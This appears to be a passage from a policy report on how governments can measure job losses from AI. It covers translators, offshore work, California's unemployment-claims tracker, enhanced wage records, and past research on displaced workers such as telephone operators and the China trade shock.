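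In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise would have. The occupation had 78,300 jobs in 2023 instead of about 106,000, making it roughly a quarter smaller than it might have been. It was growing for much of that time, and a count of layoffs would have found few of these losses.

Estimating a national total from local differences requires the further assumption that places with little use of Google Translate had no losses. Translators usually send their work electronically, so one who lives in such a place can lose a client in a city where many people use the app. If that happened often, the estimate of 28,000 is too low.

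The loss among employees also seems to predate ChatGPT. Employed translators and interpreters' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Their number barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so most of that fall probably came earlier, though the Bureau pools three years of answers, which could hide a recent drop.

**Lower rates.** The largest recent losses may be in pay per job. Many translation agencies now run a text through software first and pay a freelancer to correct the result, which the trade calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator said that agencies in legal, financial and academic work had cut their rates per word by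 about half.

A freelancer whose rate is cut in half has to work twice as fast to earn the same per hour, and one whose rate is cut by 70% has to work 3.3 times as fast. Translators in the same article said that post-editing, which is supposed to be quicker than translating, requires reading the source and the machine's version side by side to catch errors. If careful checking takes as long as translating did, a 70% cut lowers earnings from $40 an hour to $12, but the household survey would still record a full-time translator.

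These are individual accounts, and the agencies did not give their side. They can't be checked against official pay figures, which cover only employees. The median employed interpreter or translator earned $60,170 in May 2025, more than the $50,980 median for all occupations. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. Presumably that average is a mean, which high earners pull upwards.

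New freelance translation projects on the major online marketplaces also fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, the Financial Times reports from the Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute compiles. The index covers only work that clients advertise online, so it misses translators with long-standing clients, who may have fared better. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June 2024 that mass job losses among translators had not yet arrived. The number of people in the occupation supported that, but it was a poor measure of how much work they had.

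Surveys through professional associations reach some of the people whom online marketplaces miss. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association to take a survey about AI in late 2025. Respondents commonly reported losing work and shifting towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it and 52.8% were not. Only 175 people, about 6% of the members, completed the survey. Members whom AI had hurt may have been more likely to respond, but people who had already left the association were not invited.

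Translators' incomes elsewhere look mixed. According to The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025), a survey of 114 members of a Belgian translators' federation found that just over a third had lower turnover in 2024 than in 2023, 31.6% had the same and just under a third had more. In Britain, a poll by the linguists' institute CIOL found nearly a third of respondents optimistic about 2026, often because they had loyal clients and steady work. The occupation seems to be dividing between people with such clients and people who depend on agencies or marketplaces, and an average for all translators would describe neither group well.

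### Work that crosses a border

Many online freelancers live in a different country from their clients. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.3 million people worldwide worked full time through online platforms by 2020. These workers are spread over dozens of countries, so even a severe loss of work among them would barely change any national unemployment rate.

American surveys don't count a writer in Dhaka, so they miss the loss when an American firm replaces her with a chatbot. Bangladesh's statistics may not show the loss either if she keeps a few small jobs. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is about Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI for work it may also replace. They depend on clients in richer countries, and because workers on the platforms far outnumber the jobs, they have little power to resist lower rates. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform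 Work* (2026), which draws on early evidence from freelancers in Kenya, argues that studies of whole markets are too coarse because AI's effects differ between tasks within the same occupation.

Frey expects some gains in the same places. Better machine translation could let small businesses in Nairobi or Dhaka bid for foreign projects that language barriers used to rule out. A Kenyan accountant could win foreign clients in the same year that a Kenyan copywriter loses hers. Studies that follow only writing and design jobs would count the copywriter's loss but miss the accountant's gain.

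Offshore call centres raise the same problem on a larger scale, because one contract can support hundreds of jobs. Suppose a New York insurer ends its contract with a Manila call centre, where 500 people answered its calls, and uses a chatbot instead.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| US payroll and household surveys | No change |
| Layoff announcements and WARN notices in the US | Nothing, because the insurer dismisses none of its own staff |
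| US trade statistics | Slightly lower imports of services |
| Philippine employment statistics | Up to 500 fewer jobs, with no reason given |

The Philippines would lose fewer jobs if the call centre moved some of the agents to other clients. Philippine statisticians would see a contractor losing business, which also happens when a client goes bankrupt or finds a cheaper supplier in India. The insurer knows that it bought a chatbot, but it has no reason to tell the Philippine government.

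Employment in the host country can also rise while AI takes work away. Suppose a country's call centres employ a million people and have been adding 80,000 a year. If software starts to handle the simplest calls and they add only 30,000, the industry can still report record employment, even though it added 50,000 fewer jobs than expected. As with American white-collar work, that shortfall measures AI's effect only if the earlier growth would otherwise have continued, and it might have slowed anyway if clients had run out of work to send abroad.

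Offshore work also makes the American figures harder to interpret. The fall in US customer service jobs understates how much of the work AI has taken over if companies replace foreign contractors before their own staff, and overstates it if they are moving calls overseas. The employers' survey behind that figure doesn't record whether a chatbot or an agent in another country now answers the calls.

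## How could a government see sectoral losses as they happen?

To notice that one occupation is losing jobs, a government needs records that arrive quickly, include people's occupations and cover enough workers to show small changes. The household survey arrives quickly but reaches too few people, and the employers' occupation survey reaches enough but pools three years of answers. Unemployment benefit claims are more promising, because claimants name their last occupation when they apply and the state has the data as soon as they file.

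### How California's tracker works

California began publishing such data on 25 June 2026, according to California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026). The lab, a research centre at the University of California, built the California AI-Unemployment Tracker with the state department that pays unemployment benefits.

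*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Claimants choose their previous occupation from a list, and the researchers score that occupation's exposure to AI in two separate ways, using the Eloundou scores for what AI could do and records of what people use Claude for. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developers, count as highly exposed, and those in the bottom quarter, such as truck drivers, as having low exposure. Users of the tracker can split each month's claims by education, industry, region, age, gender and ethnicity.

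The benefit system sorts jobs into broader groups than the exposure scores do, so the researchers average the scores within each group, weighted by employment. One group of clerical jobs includes insurance policy clerks, who score 0.83, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. Its average is 0.53, above the 0.49 needed to count as highly exposed. Stock clerks hold a fifth of the group's jobs, and those who file for benefits under it count as highly exposed. Mixing them with more exposed workers makes any real difference between exposed and unexposed workers harder to see.

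### Results to May 2026

Across California, claims from occupations with high, moderate and low exposure have moved roughly in parallel since 2019, apart from the pandemic surge. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but Hyman and colleagues say the rise is not statistically significant. It could still represent about 4,000 of roughly 165,000 claims a month. However, the tracker does not divide claims by the number of people in each occupation, so the share would also rise if more Californians took highly exposed jobs, even if their risk of losing those jobs stayed the same.

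Some groups did show sustained increases. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50%. They also rose sharply in the information and professional services industries in 2023, and stayed high in professional services.

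These increases may largely reflect the same job losses, since a software developer with a degree who loses her job in San Francisco can be counted in all of them. The timing also suggests causes besides AI. Graduates' claims peaked in mid-2023, when technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and then fell by about a quarter while AI models improved. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' jobs to AI began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release.

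Hyman and colleagues consider their strongest evidence to be the comparison of highly exposed claimants in the Bay Area with those in the rest of California, because the two groups had moved together before the release. However, a slump confined to the technology industry would produce the same gap. The researchers reasonably reply that the end of the pandemic hiring boom does not easily explain claims that stayed high into 2026, but high interest rates or a longer slump in technology hiring could.

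The comparisons have no margins of error either. Each uses one figure per group per month, and the statistical model fits those figures exactly, so no variation is left for calculating a standard error.

### A check against known layoffs

Hyman and colleagues tested whether claims data can pick up AI-related layoffs by studying six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs, with cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the dates from the employers' legally required layoff notices. Before the layoffs, the six employers' former workers together filed about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of each layoff and stayed high afterwards, mostly among people from occupations highly exposed to AI. After allowing for normal turnover, about 58% of the affected workers filed a claim within ten weeks.

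The check shows that laid-off office workers do claim benefits, which some people had doubted. It can't show that the tracker distinguishes AI from other causes, because a mass layoff of programmers for any reason would produce the same jump. The check also relied partly on the companies' explanations, which can exaggerate AI's role.

A layoff is much easier to find when the employer and date are known. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 highly AI-exposed workers and 580 of them claim unemployment benefits in the same month. The headline figure in California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) is a three-month average, so it would rise by about 190 claims, or 0.4%. The tracker's updates show that ordinary monthly changes are larger than that.

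| 2026 | Highly exposed claims, by what AI could do | Change | Highly exposed claims, by use of Claude | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 52,300 | | 70,300 | |
| July | 52,800 | +1.0% | 72,500 | +3.1% |
| August | 52,200 | −1.2% | 71,800 | −1.0% |
| September | 49,900 | −4.4% | 65,300 | −9.1% |
| October, seasonally adjusted | 49,800 | −1.3% | 64,500 | −2.0% |

The lab judged all of these changes to be within the normal range. It described September as a modest increase after seasonal adjustment, although the unadjusted figures in the table fell. This can happen if claims usually fall more at that time of year. October's percentages are changes from September's adjusted figures. The lab will publish November's data on 17 December.

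### Who is missing from the claims

Most people unemployed in 2022 did not apply for unemployment benefits, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article cited in Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) notes that some people find new jobs quickly, some are ineligible and others never file. Self-employed people generally can't claim benefits. California pays at most $450 a week, so a developer who earned $3,000 a week would get 15% of her old pay and might not apply if she expected to find work soon.

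Claims data also largely miss beginners, who need enough past earnings to qualify. The tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too small to be reliable, although the downloadable data include them. That age group includes the 22–25-year-olds for whom payroll records show the clearest gap. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers, but this is weak evidence against the payroll results because those results reflect slower hiring.

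The next table shows what the tracker would record if a Californian insurer cut 200 posts in different ways, assuming that 58% of laid-off staff claim.

| How the insurer cuts 200 posts | Claims in California |
|---|---|
| Lays off 200 clerks | About 116 |
| Does not replace 200 clerks who retire or resign | None |
| Stops using 200 freelancers | None |
| Ends a contract with a call centre in Texas | None |

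A rise in claims is therefore a reason to investigate, but a flat line is poor evidence that an occupation is safe.

### A procedure for measuring losses

Hyman told Route Fifty (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026) that the findings are "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response". An agency could make such a signal more reliable with these steps.

1. Write down the occupations, exposure scores and cut-offs before looking at the employment figures. Otherwise analysts may settle, without meaning to, on the grouping that shows the largest loss. If better scores appear later, publish results for both sets. Hyman and colleagues did this with scores that Anthropic released in March 2026, and still found no break in any exposure group.
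2. Choose a baseline of several years and compare each month with the same month in those years. November 2022 is a risky baseline on its own, because it came near the end of a hiring boom and claims vary with the season. Graduates' highly exposed claims in May 2026 were about 23% above that month's level. They were also above their level before the pandemic, which is better evidence of a lasting change.
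3. Track hiring rates as well as separation rates, because unfilled posts produce no claims.
4. State the minimum detectable effect, based on how much the figures normally vary. If highly exposed claims typically stray 2% from their expected level, the smallest rise that the agency can reliably detect is about 2.8 × 2% = 5.6%, or 2,800 claims a month. At a 58% claim rate, that means about 4,800 extra layoffs a month.
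5. Correct for the number of groups tested, because some will appear to be losing jobs by chance.

For example, suppose an agency tests 100 occupations, none of which AI has affected. It flags an occupation as losing jobs if chance alone would produce a fall that large no more than 5% of the time.

expected false alarms = 100 × 0.05 = 5

Suppose an agency tests 100 occupations for job losses at the 5% significance level when employment hasn't changed in any of them. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Repeating the tests every month on fresh data would produce about 60 false alarms a year. A test for changes in either direction would also flag about five occupations each time, but roughly half of them would appear to be gaining jobs.

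California's tracker has a similar number of series in which an increase could appear by chance. It splits claims by 14 regions, 20 industries, four levels of education, four age bands, two genders and five ethnic groups. With two ways of scoring exposure, that makes 98 series for highly exposed claimants alone. The increases in the Bay Area and among graduates are unlikely to be due to chance, because they were large and lasted for years. But someone who scans all 98 series each month will usually find a few that look alarming.

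The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 occupations, the agency would flag only falls that chance would produce at most 0.05% of the time, which keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%. But it would miss most real losses. A less strict method ranks the occupations by the probability that chance would produce their falls, starting with the lowest. It compares the first probability with a threshold of 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, the third with 0.3% and so on, and flags every occupation up to the last one that passes. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged occupations to about one in ten.

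The next table assumes that 10 of the 100 occupations are really losing jobs and that the ordinary 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. The figures are averages over many repetitions.

| Rule | Real losers found, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for each occupation | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Ranking method | about 5 | about 0.5 | 9% |
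| 0.05% threshold for each occupation | about 2 | 0.05 | 2% |

The ranking method seems the best choice for an early warning, since officials can check a flagged occupation against other records before acting. But these calculations treat occupations as independent, and a rise in interest rates can cut jobs in many of them at once. Correcting for multiple tests cannot separate AI's effect from that of a general slump.

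### Occupations on wage records

The procedure's third step requires data on hires by occupation, which no official American source provides quickly and in detail. The most developed proposal would add occupations to records that employers already file. Every quarter, employers send their state a list of employees' names, Social Security numbers and pay, which officials use to assess unemployment taxes and benefits. State unemployment insurance systems cover about 98.5% of civilian wage and salary jobs, according to America First Policy Institute's *State Model Policy*. The Census Bureau links the lists, so researchers can follow workers between employers. But the linked data arrive four to six months late and don't include occupations, as Equitable Growth points out.

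If the records included occupations, officials could count nearly all employed customer service representatives in the country instead of estimating their number from about 780 survey respondents. They could also see how many start and leave each quarter, and what those who leave earn next. The records would still miss freelancers and arrive too late to replace benefit claims as an early warning.

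In 2018, a federal advisory council recommended enhancing the records, according to BLS (2022). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has written a model law for states, and Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, asked senators in July for the change, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) suggests that Congress either require states to collect occupations and hours or help them pay for it.

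Alaska has collected workers' occupations since the 1980s, when it wanted to train residents for oil and gas jobs. The America First Policy Institute writes that about half the states collect some extra information. But when Evermore and Raderman (2026) questioned 16 states listed as doing so for *The case for enhanced wage records*, officials in six said they collected little or nothing extra.

The Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the cost of collecting the extra data and producing new occupational forecasts at $2.6 million in the first year and about $1.5 million a year from 2028. The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note* (2021) reported an estimate of about $750,000 a year and 12 new posts, though the office could not confirm that the work needed so many people. Scaling these figures up by population gives very roughly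 $16 million to $55 million a year for the whole country.

That is a small sum for the federal government, but states would have to find the money themselves. The US Department of Labor told Louisiana that it could not pay for collecting the extra data with its federal grants for running unemployment insurance. Those grants have shrunk by more than 30% after inflation over two decades, according to Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too*.

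Employers would also bear a cost. When the Senate passed a similar requirement in 2015, opponents warned in a letter of "billions of dollars of unfunded burden", according to isolved's *APA and Others Tell Congress*. The main work is matching job titles to the government's list of about 800 occupations. Payroll companies such as ADP already do this for their own data, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects language models to make it easier, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2015. Employers that operate in several states have a stronger complaint, since they must give each state different information in a different format. Common federal standards would help, and a House Appropriations Committee draft recommends that the Department of Labor write them.

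Officials told Evermore and Raderman that some employers list everyone under one occupation, for example by recording a hospital's nurses and cleaners as doctors. If that hospital replaced its billing clerks with software, the records would show a loss of doctors. Louisiana tried rejecting reports with missing or wrong occupation codes, but employers did not resubmit them, and the state collected less in unemployment taxes. Some states are considering asking employers for job titles instead and assigning the codes themselves.

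Adding workers' occupations to wage records would add little sensitive information by itself, because the records already contain Social Security numbers and pay. But it could make people easier to identify in published data, such as the only court interpreter in a rural county. The Louisiana bill addressed this by allowing only combined figures to be released.

Britain had a similar debate when HMRC, the tax authority, consulted on collecting employees' occupations, working hours and locations. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, objected in *HMRC’s data collection proposals clash with growth and simplification agenda* that employers do not have the data readily available. It also argued that many of the proposals went beyond what HMRC needs to assess tax, and that data protection law requires organisations to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. The government later dropped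 a plan to collect more detailed data on working hours because of the burden on employers, according to Taxation's *HMRC scraps plan to collect employee working hours data*.

### Surveys, payroll companies and dashboards

Nine senators from both parties, led by Warner and Hawley, asked federal agencies in spring 2026 for better survey data on AI and work. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would add questions on AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes three monthly questions for the household survey, on whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. The answers would link each person's AI use to their job and hours, which exposure scores can't do.

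But extra questions would not make the sample larger. If costs rose in proportion to sample size, a survey large enough to detect the fall in customer service jobs would cost over eight times as much, and it would still be too small to detect losses in many smaller occupations. The senators also suggested using the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey to ask employers about the occupations of people they hire and lose. The foundation advises against this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and a longer form could drive some away.

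Private payroll data are faster and more detailed, but outsiders see them only if the company agrees, as ADP did for Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The foundation wants the Department of Labor to arrange such access and set common definitions, but does not estimate the cost. A payroll company could withdraw access at any time, and its clients are not a representative sample of employers. Workers have no say in which company processes their pay or who studies the records. Officials could limit the privacy risk by asking for monthly counts by occupation and age instead of individual records.

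Public dashboards like California's should be cheap for other states to build, because every state already has unemployment claims data. The California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* page offers its data for download, and grants from two foundations paid for part of the research. To protect claimants' privacy, the state withholds figures based on very few claims. This can hide losses in small occupations in small regions, the losses that statewide totals are least likely to show.

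### Denmark's linked registers

Denmark comes closer to having all of this in one place. It gives every resident a personal number, which its statistics office uses to link records of jobs, pay, education and benefits. Researchers can use the linked data, with names removed, under strict conditions. They can follow a translator who loses her job as she claims benefits, retrains and takes a new job at lower pay. They can also find graduates who never got a first job, because the education records are in the same system. California's tracker would include the translator only if she claimed benefits, and would miss the graduates.

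The United States could move partway toward such a system. The University of Alaska already sends student records to the state, which matches them to wage records that include occupations. A national version would need common standards and probably a new law, and Americans may be less willing than Danes to let a government link so much of their data.

Even Denmark's registers did not record who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard had to survey workers. Better records would let a government see quickly which occupations are losing jobs and what happens to the people in them. To work out whether AI is responsible, it would still have to ask employers or workers what they use AI for.

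## What happens to workers and places that lose a block of jobs at once?

Economists have used many years of pay records from some American states to follow the same workers through earlier mass layoffs. Recessions, imports and older machines caused those layoffs, not AI. People who had held their jobs for years usually lost a large part of their earnings and did not get it all back, even in towns where total employment later recovered.

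### Earnings after a mass layoff

Most later studies follow a design that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). Their data covered the quarterly earnings of 5% of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986, and the firms that employed them. They selected people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, and compared those who left between 1980 and 1986 with those who stayed. The 1992 version of the paper included 9,568 leavers and 14,028 stayers.

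Pay records don't show whether someone resigned or lost the job. The three economists therefore counted workers who left as displaced if their firm's employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. A few of these workers will have resigned, but long-serving staff rarely resign.

The loss is the stayers' change in earnings minus the leavers', the same kind of before-and-after comparison that researchers use for AI.

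Suppose a clerk earned $23,000 before she lost her job at a shrinking firm and earns $19,000 five years later, while similar clerks who stayed now earn $25,000, up from $23,000. Her loss is the $4,000 fall in her pay plus the $2,000 raise she missed, or $6,000 a year, about a quarter of her old pay. Actual long-term losses were close to this, averaging 25% a year. Earnings began to fall before people left, and even those who found work at similar firms lost a lot. The size of the loss depended little on age or sex, and more on the worker's former industry and the state of the local labour market.

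The 25% figure covers only people who had some earnings in every calendar year. It leaves out the about 20% of long-serving leavers who never again appeared in Pennsylvania's pay records because they had retired, moved away, become self-employed or stayed out of work.

Pennsylvania was also a bad place to lose a job in the early 1980s, when the western half of the state had double-digit unemployment. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and up to 15% six years later. It attributes the gap between the states to Pennsylvania's unusually high proportion of unemployment benefit recipients, who lost the most in both states. Workers displaced in Washington state during the 2007–09 recession earned 16% less than a comparison group after five years. A lasting loss of around 15% therefore seems more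 typical than 25%.

### Why recessions make it worse

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who had worked at least three years for an employer of 50 or more people, and who left when that employer cut its workforce by at least 30%. They added up the earnings these men lost over the next 20 years, discounted at 5% a year, so a dollar lost in the twentieth year counts as about 38 cents. The last column of the next table gives the constant yearly loss that would produce each total.

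| National unemployment rate at the time of the layoff | Total loss, in years of previous earnings | Equivalent loss each year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 1.4 | about 11% |
| Above 8% | 2.8 | about 22% |

At November's rate of 4.0%, the first row applies to people who lose long-held jobs. Even in this better case, they lose well over a year's pay.

The Hamilton Project (2011), a Washington economic policy group, points out that people who lose their jobs in a downturn stay out of work longer. Employers also raise their hiring standards when they have many applicants, so a skilled worker may have to take a less skilled job and start again from there. But economists can't fully explain the size of workers' earnings losses. Davis and von Wachter tested several standard models of job search, and even the best predicted losses less than a fourth as large as the real ones. The predicted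 losses also barely changed with the state of the economy.

These estimates do not apply to every layoff. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of those layoffs, perhaps most, caused little financial hardship. A call-centre worker laid off after six months has less to lose than a claims adjuster laid off after fifteen years at one insurer.

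### Death rates

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania pay records of male workers to national death records for 1980 to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than expected without the job loss. The effect shrank quickly, but after twenty years the rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, men displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

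If 3 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, between 4.5 and 6 would die in the year after a mass layoff. The risk to any one man remains small, but the extra deaths add up when thousands lose their jobs. Firms might have chosen to lay off men who were already ill, which would exaggerate the effect. But a firm that cuts a third of its staff has less choice about whom to lay off, so studying mass layoffs reduces this problem.

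### When the old occupation has changed

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. For a displaced worker who loses 20% of her earnings, technological change would account for about 9 percentage points. Braxton and Taska measured how fast technology was changing each occupation by tracking the skills employers asked for, using data on nearly all online job advertisements.

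If a draughtsman loses his job after his occupation has moved to new design software that he can't use, he has to find an occupation where his skills are still useful, and it usually pays less. The evidence for this comes mainly from workers who left the occupations most exposed to technological change. AI could have the same effect even when the original layoff has nothing to do with technology. If AI changes what employers expect of accountants, an accountant who loses her job in an ordinary merger will find it harder to return to accounting at her old pay, but a count of layoffs caused by AI would not include her.

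Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to more demanding occupations caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding occupations never did (cited in Manning and Aguirre, 2026, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*).

An occupation can grow even while some of its existing workers lose earnings. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compares the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technology that saves labour from technology that makes workers more productive. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for workers of all kinds. Technology that made workers more productive raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but the occupation's older and highly paid workers still tended to lose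 earnings.

### The telephone operators

Studies of mass layoffs follow the people who lost their jobs, but they provide little evidence about the younger people who would have taken those jobs later. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows both groups through one of the largest automation projects in American history.

In 1920 telephone operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. They made up about 2% of all working women in the United States and 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940 it installed mechanical switches, which let people dial their own local calls, across more than half of the American network.

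Each telephone exchange switched to dial service in a few minutes, but similar places switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in company archives and thousands of newspaper reports. They focused on about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people and compared employment changes in the 261 that had switched by 1940 with changes in the rest. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

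National figures hid the loss of telephone operators' jobs to automation for a decade. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T was automating it. By 1940 it had fallen 16%, to 153,000. Based on the census shares, young, white, American-born women lost about 65,000 operator jobs during the 1930s, while everyone else gained about 36,000. Today's payroll records show a similar pattern among software developers, with fewer young people and more older ones.

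**Existing operators.** Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already operators to the next census, ten years later. Most had changed their surnames on marriage, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled online, and found about 27,500 operators. They compared each one with working women of similar age and family circumstances from her neighbourhood, in cities that switched and cities that didn't. The next table shows the effect of a switch after ten years, in percentage points, by the woman's age at the start.

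| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| Still working at all | −3.6 | −2.8* | −3.2* | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | +10.1 | +6.2* | +18.6 | +6.1* |

\* Could be due to chance at the usual 5% level.

Women over 25 were the most likely to stop working, and those in their early twenties were the most likely to move to lower-paid occupations. Among operators who were still working, typical pay in the occupations they now held was about 5% lower than it would have been without the switch. Very few found other work in the telephone industry or ran a switchboard for another kind of employer. Turnover reached 40% a year, so these averages include many women who would have left the job anyway. The losses were probably larger for women who had wanted to stay.

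Young women who reached working age after a switch did much better than the operators before them. The share of all 16–25-year-olds working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed, rising by 0.03 points. More of them became secretaries and typists, which paid about the same, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, went mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

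The estimate for total employment is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.43 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. That interval includes the 0.66-point fall that would have occurred if none of the would-be operators had found other work. Feigenbaum and Gross can reject that outcome only at roughly the 10% level. They also found no sign of lower wages, but they could have missed a change of up to 10% in either direction.

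Cheaper calls can't explain why employment held up, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch. The newcomers did not seem to take jobs from other women either. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not previously employed secretaries or typists, which suggests that employers found new uses for young women with office skills. But employment did fall after a switch in the cities that the Great Depression had hit hardest, and the adjustment was weaker in cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men.

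### Chinese imports and local labour markets

Telephone automation took about 2% of young women's jobs in a city. Some American towns lost far more when imports from China surged after 2000. Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations that year, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Places that made goods such as textiles and furniture faced the new competition, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025).

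The three economists set out their method in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work, and calculated how exposed each one was to Chinese competition:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in imports per American worker in that industry)

If furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion and American furniture makers employ 500,000 people, imports rise by $20,000 per furniture worker. A zone with 10% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of $2,000 per worker, and a zone with 1% has $200. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each extra $1,000 of exposure over a decade lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. That share would therefore fall by about 1.1 points more in the first zone than in the second.

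Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories too. To remove this effect, they estimated exposure from China's sales to eight other rich countries, which reflect changes in China more than American demand.

A later paper by Acemoglu, Autor and others (2016) estimated the total loss from Chinese competition at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Spread evenly, that is at most 17,000 a month, or about 1% of the layoffs in a normal month of 2025. These losses would hardly have shown in a national layoff count, although some towns lost their main employers.

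### Places recovered, but many workers did not

Growth in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the damage to local employment had not faded by 2019. Import competition had lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and 86% of that loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39. Areas with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries did worse.

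*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records that follow individuals to study who held the jobs. It found that the total number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but the share of residents with jobs stayed low and manufacturing kept shrinking. The next table uses invented numbers to show how all three results can be true in one town.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 |
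|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age residents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Factory jobs | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Other jobs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| All jobs | 7,000 | 6,400 | 7,100 |
| Share of residents with jobs | 70.0% | 64.0% | 64.5% |

Measured by the number of jobs, this is a full recovery, but the new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former factory workers accounted for very little of the growth in other sectors. A machinist who was 40 when his plant closed in 2003 was 56 in 2019, and was probably still living in the same area and earning less than he would have if the plant had stayed open.

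The 2021 paper inferred from local totals that people had adjusted mainly by leaving work, but the other paper's individual records show that most of the original workers stayed in the labour force at lower earnings. The individual records are more reliable on this point, because a place's employment rate doesn't show which residents are out of work. According to *Places versus People*, workers in import-competing industries also had slower earnings growth in Finland, Germany and Britain, so the American result is not unique to American institutions.

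### Critics and national gains

The main objection to the local method is that it measures only differences between places. If Chinese imports made clothes cheaper everywhere, every zone gained, and the comparison doesn't show that gain. The method can also miss jobs that cheap imported parts created at firms further along the supply chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2018) included these firms and concluded that trade with China raised total American employment. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) found that growth in American exports made up for much of the job loss from imports.

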